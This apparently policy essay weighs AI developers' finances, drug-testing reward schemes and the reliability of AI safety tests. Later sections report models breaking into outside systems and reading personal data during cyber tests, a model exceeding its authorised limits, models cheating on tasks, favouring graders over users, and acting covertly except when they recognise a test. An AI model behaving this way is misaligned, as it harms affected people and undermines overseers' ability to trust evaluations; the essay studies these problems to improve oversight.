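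At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average $116 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about 70% just to cover them. However, The Indian Express (2026) reports that either side can cancel an agreement worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's rocket company, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

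This is a much larger financial risk than any in Anthropic's past research. But the risk is that customers will buy less than expected, not that experiments will fail. Investors cannot easily diversify away a slump in demand, so they have good reason to want a higher return.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI looks more like a company that depends on patient investors. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion, but most of that arose outside OpenAI's operations, so the figure, like Anthropic's net loss, is a poor guide to the cost of research.

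These figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the Financial Times verified the statement, which makes it much better evidence than the 2024 spending documents. But OpenAI has not published it in a prospectus, where investors could hold the company legally responsible for mistakes.

In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent $2.76. Anthropic then nearly broke even, while Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in 2026. One developer's accounts therefore cannot show what the whole industry needs. Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Because Microsoft also earns money as a supplier, as Amazon and Google do from Anthropic, it may accept a lower return on its shares than other investors would.

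### Why $1.75 trillion is not what investors earned

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion including staff options, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its investors did not make 12 times their money, even though that valuation is 12 times the $141.1 billion the company had raised by June.

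Much of the value belongs to people who invested work rather than cash. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Other employees hold shares and options too. The $1.75 trillion also includes about $79 billion that Anthropic received from the public offering and another $26 billion from seven technology companies. Adding both amounts to the money raised earlier reduces the ratio of value to money raised from 12 to about 7.

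Investors also bought their shares at very different prices. The table uses the valuations in Sacra's *Anthropic*, adjusted for the shares that Anthropic sold in later rounds. The adjustment leaves out shares issued to staff or in exchange for notes, so the figures are probably a little high.

| When the investor bought | Anthropic's valuation | Value of $1 at the first-day close |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $21 |
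| September 2025 | $183 billion | $7.60 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $4.00 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.70 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $1.17 |

Anthropic raised $108 billion in the three rounds from September 2025 to May 2026, roughly three-quarters of all the money it raised before its listing. On average, each dollar invested in those rounds was worth about $3 on the first day of trading. The few who invested in the $124 million round of 2021 did far better, but that round supplied less than a thousandth of the total.

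Tripling one's money in a year or less is still an extraordinary return, but investors probably did not need it. By the required-multiple formula, someone who wanted 12% a year in February 2026 would have needed a fourfold gain by November only if they thought Anthropic had a 27% chance of success and would otherwise be worthless. Few people can have been that pessimistic about a company whose revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year. Investors more likely hoped for a smaller gain and got more than they expected.

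Most of these gains are also unrealized. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed 13% lower. Existing holders cannot all sell at once because Anthropic's restrictions on sales lift in stages, with about 23 possible release dates or events, according to The National Law Review. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, many may never sell near the first-day price.

Investors who bought at the first-day closing price have earned nothing yet. For them to get 12% a year from steady profits, Anthropic would have to make a profit of $210 billion a year, about three times its present revenue. They need such high profits only because they paid so much for the shares. A high share price cannot show that the research would have stopped if the price had been lower.

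### Developers that disappeared

Anthropic also gets attention because it succeeded. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, another young AI developer, in 2024. A fair estimate of investors' returns would include what they got back from companies like these.

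Suppose an investor put the same amount into Anthropic in September 2025 and into each of four other developers that became worthless. The Anthropic stake would have grown 7.6 times, so the investor would have ended up with about 1.5 times the total invested. With nine worthless developers instead of four, the investor would have lost about a quarter of the money. Studies of venture capital found returns about this uneven, but there is no full list of AI developers and their investors' returns. Without one, Anthropic's rise is as misleading a guide to the average return as Google's was in 1999.

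### Rivals that copy

A developer can succeed in its research and still lose money if others copy the result. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost of developing a model is finding out what works, a rival that learns this from the leader can produce a similar model for a fraction of the cost. One way to learn it is distillation, training a model on the answers of the leader's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

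If the first developer spends $1 billion and a copier $200 million, and competition then drives down prices until each takes in $500 million, the copier profits by $300 million and the first developer loses $500 million. Investors who foresee this might refuse to fund the first developer even if its research were certain to succeed. This is a better argument for protecting profits than the number of failed experiments, but it supports protection against copying rather than high profits for every developer, because the copier took little of the risk.

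There is little evidence that copying makes research much cheaper. If copying did, developers behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research money on final training runs than frontier developers do. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but its share is close to OpenAI's when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is also close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

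Despite copying and competition, Anthropic still charges customers far more than it costs to serve them. According to Sacra, the company estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Some of that revenue probably came from the copiers, though Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the company did not say how much.

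### What safety has cost investors

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The delay protected the public from criminals who might steal the model, but it also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

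Another interruption had more to do with danger to others. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computer systems because a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model took administrator control of a system and read someone's personal data. The company suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises.

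If a month's delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by a month and changed nothing else, the company would be worth about 0.9% less at a 12% cost of capital, or $16 billion less at the first-day close. That would pay for a huge amount of safety work, but the shares lost about 15 times as much value between the opening and the close on their first day. Investors had read about the delay before the sale and still paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's original range of $70 to $78. Nobody knows what they would have paid without the delay, but it clearly didn't stop them from buying.

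Losing customers to a rival would be more serious than the wait. Sacra describes companies moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic as each release changes which model is best. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Zvi attributes part of this to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. If a delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by 10% for a year, it would lose almost $7 billion at the third quarter's rate of revenue, and some of those customers might never return.

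Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on listing day to take as long as safety requires, in training as well as release, and said the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". But Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company and will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does. Both can be true if Amodei meant that he would hold back a particular model he thought unsafe, but the prospectus gives investors less reason than his promise does to expect a long pause. Competition helps to explain the prospectus's condition. If every developer had to wait, none would lose customers to a faster rival, and the cost to investors would be closer to that of the month's wait alone.

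Shareholders could not force Anthropic to hurry. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in the public offering on these terms, so they evidently do not insist on the power to overrule a safety decision, at least while the company is growing this fast.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up revenue because of a safety test, and OpenAI made the decision itself while it was losing a lot of money.

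The case also shows why shelving a model may cost less than it seems to. OpenAI still had its earlier models to sell, and it kept the data, the methods and the model itself. By the time Anthropic's prospectus came out, Zvi was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the new model reuses most of the work, investors have lost some months of extra revenue and the cost of repairs rather than their whole investment.

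### Figures that would settle more of the dispute

Developers' accounts are good enough to reject the simplest argument for high returns, which is that developers need them because many experiments fail. Final training runs are a small part of research spending, but the experiments around them are also a cost of making models, and Anthropic's customers now pay nearly all of that cost. Investors need to recover it and earn a return for the financial risk of the company as a whole, but the size of that return can't be worked out from the number of failed experiments.

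The most useful evidence would be what investors expected when they put in their money. Venture funds and cloud companies write down how likely they think success is and what they would earn from it. If investors in February 2026 thought Anthropic had a 90% chance of success, a limit on their returns could have been quite low without driving them away, but if they thought the chance was 30%, the same limit might have stopped the funding round. Regulators could ask for these records in confidence.

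Developers could also report costs and revenue for each model over its lifetime, including models they finished but never sold. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it divides the cost between research and serving customers. If developers all divided this cost by the same rule, outsiders could compare them and check whether a model earns back its research costs before the next one replaces it.

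Of the information missing from developers' accounts, the cost of safety is the easiest to supply. For each model, a developer could publish the date it was ready to sell, the date it went on sale, and how much of the time in between was spent on safety tests and repairs. With data from several dozen releases, investors and regulators could estimate the cost of a delay instead of relying on a company's warning that delays might hurt it.

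## Whether paying for tests has worked in medicine

Since 1997, the United States has rewarded drug companies for running certain tests, under a scheme called paediatric exclusivity. It is the closest existing case of a return that depends on testing. Researchers have estimated what the tests cost, what the companies earned and what doctors learned, which nobody can yet do for safety tests of AI. Three other schemes, for rare diseases, neglected diseases and a vaccine, pay mostly when a company brings a product to patients.

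### Six months of sales for a study in children

Children often take medicines that companies have tested only in adults. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) reports that, historically, only about a quarter of approved drugs had enough data to support instructions for children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data, but very few did. In 1997 Congress offered them six more months without generic competition in return.

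The FDA sends the company a written request listing the studies it wants and a deadline. The company has 180 days to accept or decline. If it accepts, it runs the studies and submits the reports, and the FDA then has 180 days to decide whether they qualify. If they qualify, the six months are added to the company's existing patents and exclusivity for the active ingredient, whatever form the drug takes. The FDA's *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A* gives the example of a company that sells the same ingredient as an oral medicine, a skin cream and an eye treatment. One qualifying set of studies extends protection for all three.

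The United States Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs* (2011) lets the FDA judge only whether the studies fairly respond to its request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet the reporting rules, so the drug does not have to work in children. FDA's *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), a draft guide for companies, adds that a company that ran the studies as requested still qualifies for the reward if they produce nothing useful, because the FDA usually helped to design them. A company that enrols too few children to give a meaningful result may not qualify.

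The company cannot keep a bad result secret. The FDA must publish its medical and statistical reviews, with trade secrets removed, within 210 days of receiving the reports. The drug's label must also describe the findings, even if they are negative or inconclusive. The FDA applies the publication rule even to companies that fail to earn the reward.

### Paying for the test, whatever it finds

Suppose a study costs $12 million and the reward is worth $50 million. If the government paid only for good results, a company that saw a 20% chance of success would expect to receive $10 million, less than the study costs, and would leave the drug untested. Doctors might keep prescribing it to children, even though a warning is especially valuable for a drug that will probably fail its study. If the government pays for any completed study, the company will run it whatever the chance of success and has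 less reason to choose an easy test.

Paying for the test can also be cheaper. A prize for passing often has to be several times the cost of the safety work. A company that is sure to be paid for a completed study needs only its costs back, plus something for the damage a bad result might do to its other sales:

reward > cost of the test + (chance of a bad result × loss from a bad result)

If the $12 million study had a 20% chance of a finding that cost the company $100 million in lost sales and lawsuits, the reward would have to exceed $32 million.

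One of the drugs Li and colleagues examined was a treatment for depression and anxiety. The company's eight trials did not show that the drug worked in children, and the FDA added its most prominent kind of warning, about suicidal behaviour. The researchers estimated that the company still gained $242 million. A scheme that rewarded only success would have paid the company nothing and might never have led to the warning.

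### What the studies cost and what companies earned

Li and colleagues chose one drug from each of nine areas of medicine, out of the 59 drugs whose makers submitted studies between 2002 and 2004. They estimated costs from the final study reports and income from the drugs' sales. The median cost was $12.3 million per request, and the median net gain was $134 million after tax. The results varied widely, as five of the nine drugs show.

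| Condition studied | Cost after tax | Net gain | What the label said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9 million | $508 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7 million | $242 million | Not shown to work; suicide warning |
| Type 2 diabetes | $6.2 million | $134 million | Too little data to recommend it |
| High blood pressure | $10.4 million | $41 million | New dosing instructions |
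| Bacterial infection | $13.2 million | Loss of $8.9 million | Approved for young children, but not for meningitis |

The reward depends on the drug's total sales, which are mostly to adults, so it has little connection to what the studies cost or how much they help children. Under the researchers' assumptions, six months of protection for a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales is worth about $158 million after discounts, production and selling costs, and tax. For a drug with yearly sales of $181 million, the median for all 59 drugs, it is worth about $29 million. Five of the nine sampled drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of all 59, so the typical company earned much less than the sample suggests.

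The estimates are also high because Li and colleagues credited the scheme with all the sales in the extra six months, though a brand keeps some customers after generics arrive. If generics would have taken 55% of sales, the median gain falls from $134 million to about $71 million.

A larger study by Sinha, Kesselheim and colleagues still found high returns. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, reports that the study covered 54 drugs rewarded between 2007 and 2012, with 141 trials and 20,240 children. The trials cost a total of $4.9 billion. Brennan gives the median cost as $36.4 million per trial, but judging by the total, this is probably the figure per drug. The median net return was $176 million, and *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants* reports that the middle half of the drugs returned between $47 million and $404 million.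 The median ratio of net return to cost was 6.8.

Cancer drugs show a similar spread. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, examined four drugs and estimated that the pediatric studies cost an average of $39 million. Extra revenue averaged $309 million and ranged from $42 million to $741 million. These revenue figures overstate the gain because they don't subtract the cost of making and selling the drugs. Four drugs are also too few to establish an average. Only one of the four gained an approved use in children.

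All four companies earned the reward between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved their drugs. The scheme gives companies a reason to wait, because the extra months come at the end of the patent however early the studies finish. At a 10% cost of capital, $30 million spent ten years before the reward has cost the company $78 million by the time it collects, compared with $36 million if it spends the money two years before. The FDA sets a deadline in each request, but it has generally sent requests only after approving the drug for adults.

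### What doctors learned

Of the 59 drugs in the 2002 to 2004 group, 20 had one or more important label changes: 12 gained a statement that they did not work in children, nine gained new safety information and five had a dose change. *Impact of pediatric exclusivity on drug labeling and demonstrations of efficacy* (Wharton, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) found that 92% of the 189 drugs rewarded from 1998 to 2012 gained new information about children, and 57% gained a new or wider approved use. So for about a third of these drugs, the studies gave doctors new information without giving the company a new market.

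Companies could decline the requests, and some did. By 2007 they had accepted 173 of 214, according to *Pediatric drugs get labeling changes* (2007). When a company refuses, the law allows the FDA to refer the studies to a public foundation, if the foundation has the money, or to consider requiring the company to do them.

A separate law has required studies in children for many new drugs since 2003, without paying for them. The FDA counted 768 products whose labels changed between 2002 and 2019 because of the two laws. Required studies alone accounted for 63% of the changes, rewarded studies alone for 21%, and studies under both laws for 16%. In 2023 the FDA therefore proposed to stop offering the reward for studies that companies already have to do.

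Craven (2023), in *Commenters push back on FDA’s plans for PREA compliance, pediatric exclusivity*, describes the industry's objections. The drug company Eli Lilly argued that nobody can separate the effects of two laws that have operated together. AbbVie, another drug company, warned that firms that had already studied every relevant use in adults would have no way left to earn the reward. Lilly is right that the counts do not prove what either law would have achieved alone, but a company that is legally required to run a study does not need a reward of hundreds of millions of dollars to run it.

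Required studies can be slow to produce new labeling. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* followed 117 drugs with required studies due by the end of 2024. Only 55% had new information about children on the label by then, after 5.6 years on average. Findings that a drug was unsafe or did not work took 8.3 years. The 92% for rewarded drugs is not directly comparable, because it leaves out companies that never finished. As a share of the 401 requests that the FDA sent from 1998 to 2012, the figure is about 43%, though some of those studies were probably still under way.

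The European Union requires the studies and offers a six-month extension, but the complaint there is that companies get too little. *Changing incentives to ACCELERATE drug development for paediatric cancer* cites estimates that the rules cost the industry €16.8 billion from 2008 to 2015, while the rewards were worth about €0.9 billion from 2007 to 2015. These figures overstate the gap, because many companies that paid for studies in those years would collect the reward later. Still, whether six months is far too much or too little can depend on the market.

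### Tax credits and exclusivity for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* explains that the act's incentives include grants, a tax credit for clinical trials, a waiver of the FDA's application fee and seven years of exclusivity. The credit, which AI safety proposals have copied, originally covered half the cost of trials and has covered a quarter since 2018. A company gets it whether or not the drug works. Exclusivity begins only when the FDA approves the drug, and it stops competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease.

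The seven years of orphan exclusivity run at the same time as the drug's patents, so their advantage over the six months is smaller than it looks. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* cites research that found orphan exclusivity added only 0.8 years of protection on average. The exclusivity matters most for drugs with weak patents or none.

Companies brought fewer than ten treatments for rare diseases to the American market in the decade before the Act, and several hundred since. Advances in genetics and biotechnology explain some of that growth, so the comparison exaggerates what the incentives achieved. Critics add that some of the money goes to drugs that companies would have developed anyway. Humira went on sale in 2002 for rheumatoid arthritis, which is common, and later gained orphan status for rarer conditions, including a form of childhood arthritis. Companies may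 have needed the incentives to test it for those conditions, but not to invent it.

### Vouchers for a faster review

Since 2007, the FDA has given a priority review voucher to any company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases. Congress later added rare childhood diseases. The company can use the voucher to get a faster FDA review of another drug, with a target of six months instead of ten, or it can sell the voucher. One voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014 and another for $350 million in 2015. As the FDA issued more vouchers, the price settled at around $100 million.

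That price is about what four months of sales are worth. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales would earn about $105 million after tax in that time. But the price depends on how many vouchers are for sale and how many companies have a promising drug to hurry through review, not on what the original research cost or how many patients it helped.

The first voucher went to Novartis in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria drug that patients in many other countries had been taking for years. Congress tightened the rules in 2017 to require new clinical research. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said that vouchers had been a factor in their decisions, but companies that benefit from a reward have a reason to say that it influences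 them.

### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to bring vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, to poor countries. Suppliers had to offer doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the fund paid them a further $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of those doses. Each supplier's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply.

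A company that promised 30 million doses a year, for example, was offering 15% of the 200 million target, so it could earn up to $225 million from the fund. If it sold all 300 million doses over ten years at the maximum price, it would take in $1.275 billion, or an average of $4.25 per dose. It would earn nothing if countries did not order its vaccine.

More than 150 million children received the vaccines, but people disagree about how much of this the fund caused. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the first suppliers, had nearly finished developing their vaccines for rich countries, so the promise can hardly have paid for the original research. Supporters reply that the fund was meant to get factories built for poor countries, and that the pneumococcal vaccine reached those countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued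 that the companies were charging too much. In 2020 an Indian manufacturer agreed to supply its own version for $2 a dose, which supports the charity's view, though that version came a decade later and charities had helped pay for its development.

### How to avoid paying too much

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who pays | How the size was set | Whether companies were overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
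| Paediatric exclusivity | Completed studies, whatever the result | Patients and insurers, through higher prices | Six months for every drug | Heavily for best-selling drugs, but some small drugs lost money |
| Orphan Drug Act | Spending on trials for the credit, approval for exclusivity | Taxpayers, patients and insurers | A fixed share of costs and seven years | Probably, where the drug also had a large market |
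| Priority review vouchers | Approval of a qualifying drug | The company that buys the voucher | The market price | Clearly so for some existing drugs |
| Vaccine commitment | Delivery of doses | Donors, with recipient countries sharing the basic price | A fixed fund and price ceiling | Disputed |

Paediatric exclusivity overpays because the reward is tied to sales, and a shorter extension would not solve this. Li and colleagues calculated that a three-month extension would still have given the reflux drug's maker $250 million, and would have increased the loss on the antibiotic, which is the kind of drug children need. Brennan reports that Sinha and colleagues suggested a fixed award for each completed study instead. A company with the median cost and return received about $212 million for $36 million of studies. A cash award of twice the cost would have paid it $73 million, and would have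 given a company with a small market the same profit margin.

Exclusivity has survived partly because legislators don't have to vote to spend money on it. KEI (2023), a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, calls it an off-budget way to fund studies. Patients and insurers pay through higher prices, so the studies don't compete with schools or roads for public money. A fixed award would probably cost the public less, but a government would have to budget for it.

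The other way to overpay is to reward a company for work it has already done or must do anyway. It is better to require the basic studies and pay only for useful work beyond them, as the FDA proposed in 2023.

### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the written request almost exactly. The regulator would name a test, set a deadline, and pay a fixed fee for a complete report that the developer could not withhold. Academic groups and small developers might gladly accept these terms.

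A frontier developer would have more to lose from a bad result. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that delays the release by a month, costing the developer $300 million in profit. The developer would volunteer only for a fee of more than $62 million, of which $60 million would compensate it for the risk of a delay. A law that required the test would cost the government far less. Voluntary payments are better suited to extra tests that are unlikely to stop a sale, or to tests of models already in use.

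Disclosing test results would also have different effects for AI than for drugs. Doctors stop prescribing a drug to children when they read that it harms them, but a report that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks may lead criminals to look for it. Regulators should therefore see every result, but may have to withhold some details from the public until the developer has repaired the model.

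Extra months of exclusivity would be a weaker reward for AI developers than for drug companies. A successful drug can sell well until its patent expires, so six more months of protection are valuable. Anthropic, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month for six months and $50 million a month once something better replaces it. Six extra months of protection after the first year would cover at most $300 million of sales, while releasing the model four months earlier, before rivals catch up, could bring in $4 billion. If AI needed approval, a voucher for faster review would therefore be a stronger reward than extra exclusivity, but it would also press examiners to hurry where mistakes could do the most damage.

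Drug exclusivity also depends on a clear definition of a copy. A generic contains the same active ingredient, and the FDA keeps it off the market by delaying its approval. Rival AI models do similar work without being copies. To give a developer real exclusivity, a government would have to ban models that other companies built independently. That would create a monopoly and leave customers with fewer alternatives if the protected model proved unsafe. Protection against distillation would be narrower, but rivals could still train competing models from scratch.

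Finally, payment on approval or delivery may come too late for AI, because a model can do harm before it goes on sale. A paediatric study can wait until adults are using the drug, because the only children at risk are those who take it. For frontier models, a regulator would have to request some tests during training and others before the developer gives the model internet access, and pay for each test as it is completed.

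## Whether AI safety tests are reliable enough to carry money

If a government promises a company a fee for completing a test, it owes the fee regardless of the result, so an inaccurate test does not affect who gets paid. But prizes and licences depend on the result, so every error either rewards a company with a dangerous model or denies a prize or licence to one with a harmless model.

### What a pass is worth

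Suppose developers submit 100 models, 20 of them unsafe. A test catches 70% of the unsafe models but also fails 10% of the safe ones.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe models | 6 | 14 |
| 80 safe models | 72 | 8 |

Six of the 78 models that pass are unsafe, or about 8%. In general, if u is the share of all models that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe models that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it fails,

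unsafe share of passing models = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

Whether 8% is low enough depends on how much damage an unsafe model does. Suppose each model brings $2 billion in benefits. If an unsafe model does $20 billion of damage on average, the expected damage from a passing model is about $1.5 billion, and a regulator should license it. If an unsafe model does $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $3.8 billion, and the regulator should refuse the model even though it passed. A pass would then justify a licence only if fewer than 4% of passing models were unsafe, so the test would have to catch more than 85% of the unsafe ones.

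These percentages are invented, and regulators do not have reliable ones for frontier models. A published score shows how a model did on a test, not how often the test is wrong. To measure the test's error rate, testers would need models they already know to be unsafe.

Rare behaviour is particularly hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if all 1,000 attempts are safe, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so even one failure in 10,000 could mean hundreds of failures a day.

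### When developers train towards the test

A test that catches 70% of unsafe models would probably catch fewer once money depended on the result. A developer whose model fails can make the model safer, or it can adjust the model just enough to pass that particular test. Suppose developers repair seven of the 14 unsafe models that failed and adjust the other seven to pass. The eight safe models that failed also pass on the second attempt. All 100 models have now passed, and 13 of them are unsafe.

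The test has still done some good, because 20 models were unsafe to begin with. But the pass rate has risen from 78% to 100%, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe has risen from 8% to 13%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think a pass had become more reassuring.

If developers learn to pass the test without making their models safer, the catch rate falls and a pass means less.

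| Share of unsafe models caught | Unsafe share of passing models |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the test fails safe and unsafe models equally often, so a pass provides no information at all.

Training towards the test also raises the reward a government has to offer. For example, a developer might have an unsafe model with a 30% chance of passing. It could spend $50 million to make the model safe, which would raise the chance to 90%, or $5 million to adjust the model to the test, which would raise the chance to 80% but leave the model just as dangerous.

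| Reward for passing | Gain from doing nothing | Gain from adjusting | Gain from safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.5 million | −$1 million | −$45.5 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $75 million | $40 million |
| $500 million | $150 million | $395 million | $400 million |

Any reward between $10 million and $450 million makes adjusting the most profitable choice. A licence to sell a model worth $2.2 billion would make the safety work pay, but not if adjusting raised the chance of passing to 88%. If adjusting raised the chance of passing as much as safety work does, no reward would be large enough to make the safety work pay.

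This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied the effects with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as this training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for.

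### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

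A prize for honest behaviour would presumably have rewarded that. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Tests could greatly understate how often a model acts covertly in real use. For example, a model might act covertly in 4% of the situations it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

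Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, if the reasoning is legible and honest. They can also examine what the model did in ordinary work. Apollo Research plans to do both at OpenAI, looking for models' attempts to undermine their developers' controls during internal use and checking whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. Records of real work are harder for a developer to stage than a test, but they come from a model that is already in use.

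### Scores that depend on the set-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

A model's score can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the testers leave those tasks out. A contract that paid for a score of 60% would need to specify which rule applied. The cheating may matter more for safety than any of the three scores.

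The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for the model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% on software that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability, not safety, but a payment for reaching 80% would have been earned only with the second software.

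A developer competing for a prize wants to run its model with the software that gets the most out of it. But in a test for dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score, and so from simple software that misses what a determined criminal could achieve with the model.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

Even an accurate test is useless if the tester misreports the result. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay their own auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but when the researchers had the emissions measured independently, 59% did.

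The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly selected about half for a new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less. This is unusually good evidence, because the plants under the new system were chosen at random and the researchers could check the auditors' reports against physical measurements. But the experiment made several changes at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating the measurements.

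Misreporting makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. If testers find 70% of the unsafe models but report only half of those, the effective catch rate is 35%, and the share of passing models that are unsafe rises from 8% to 15%.

Rivals could also test each other. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has the expertise and a reason to look hard for faults. But each company knows that the other will test its models in turn, which may encourage both to be lenient.

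### Paying testers to stay alert

A government might pay evaluators only when they catch an unsafe company. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both Eyes Open* that this could lead to a situation where no company is unsafe but no evaluator could detect one that was. In their model, the government licenses private evaluators and every AI company has to use one. A careful evaluator spends one unit more than a lax one and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax evaluator detects nothing. Companies can see which kind of evaluator they have before they decide how safe to be.

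The model compares two ways of paying evaluators. A bounty goes only to an evaluator that catches an unsafe company. What the researchers call a vigilant incentive goes to every evaluator, but the government takes it back from any evaluator that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what an evaluator earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful evaluator | Bounty, lax evaluator | Vigilant, careful evaluator | Vigilant, lax evaluator |
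|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When an evaluator is paid a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour, careful evaluation deters that behaviour, so the evaluator earns fewer bounties. It then stops spending on detection, and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive makes careful evaluation worthwhile in the most important case, when companies adapt to the evaluator.

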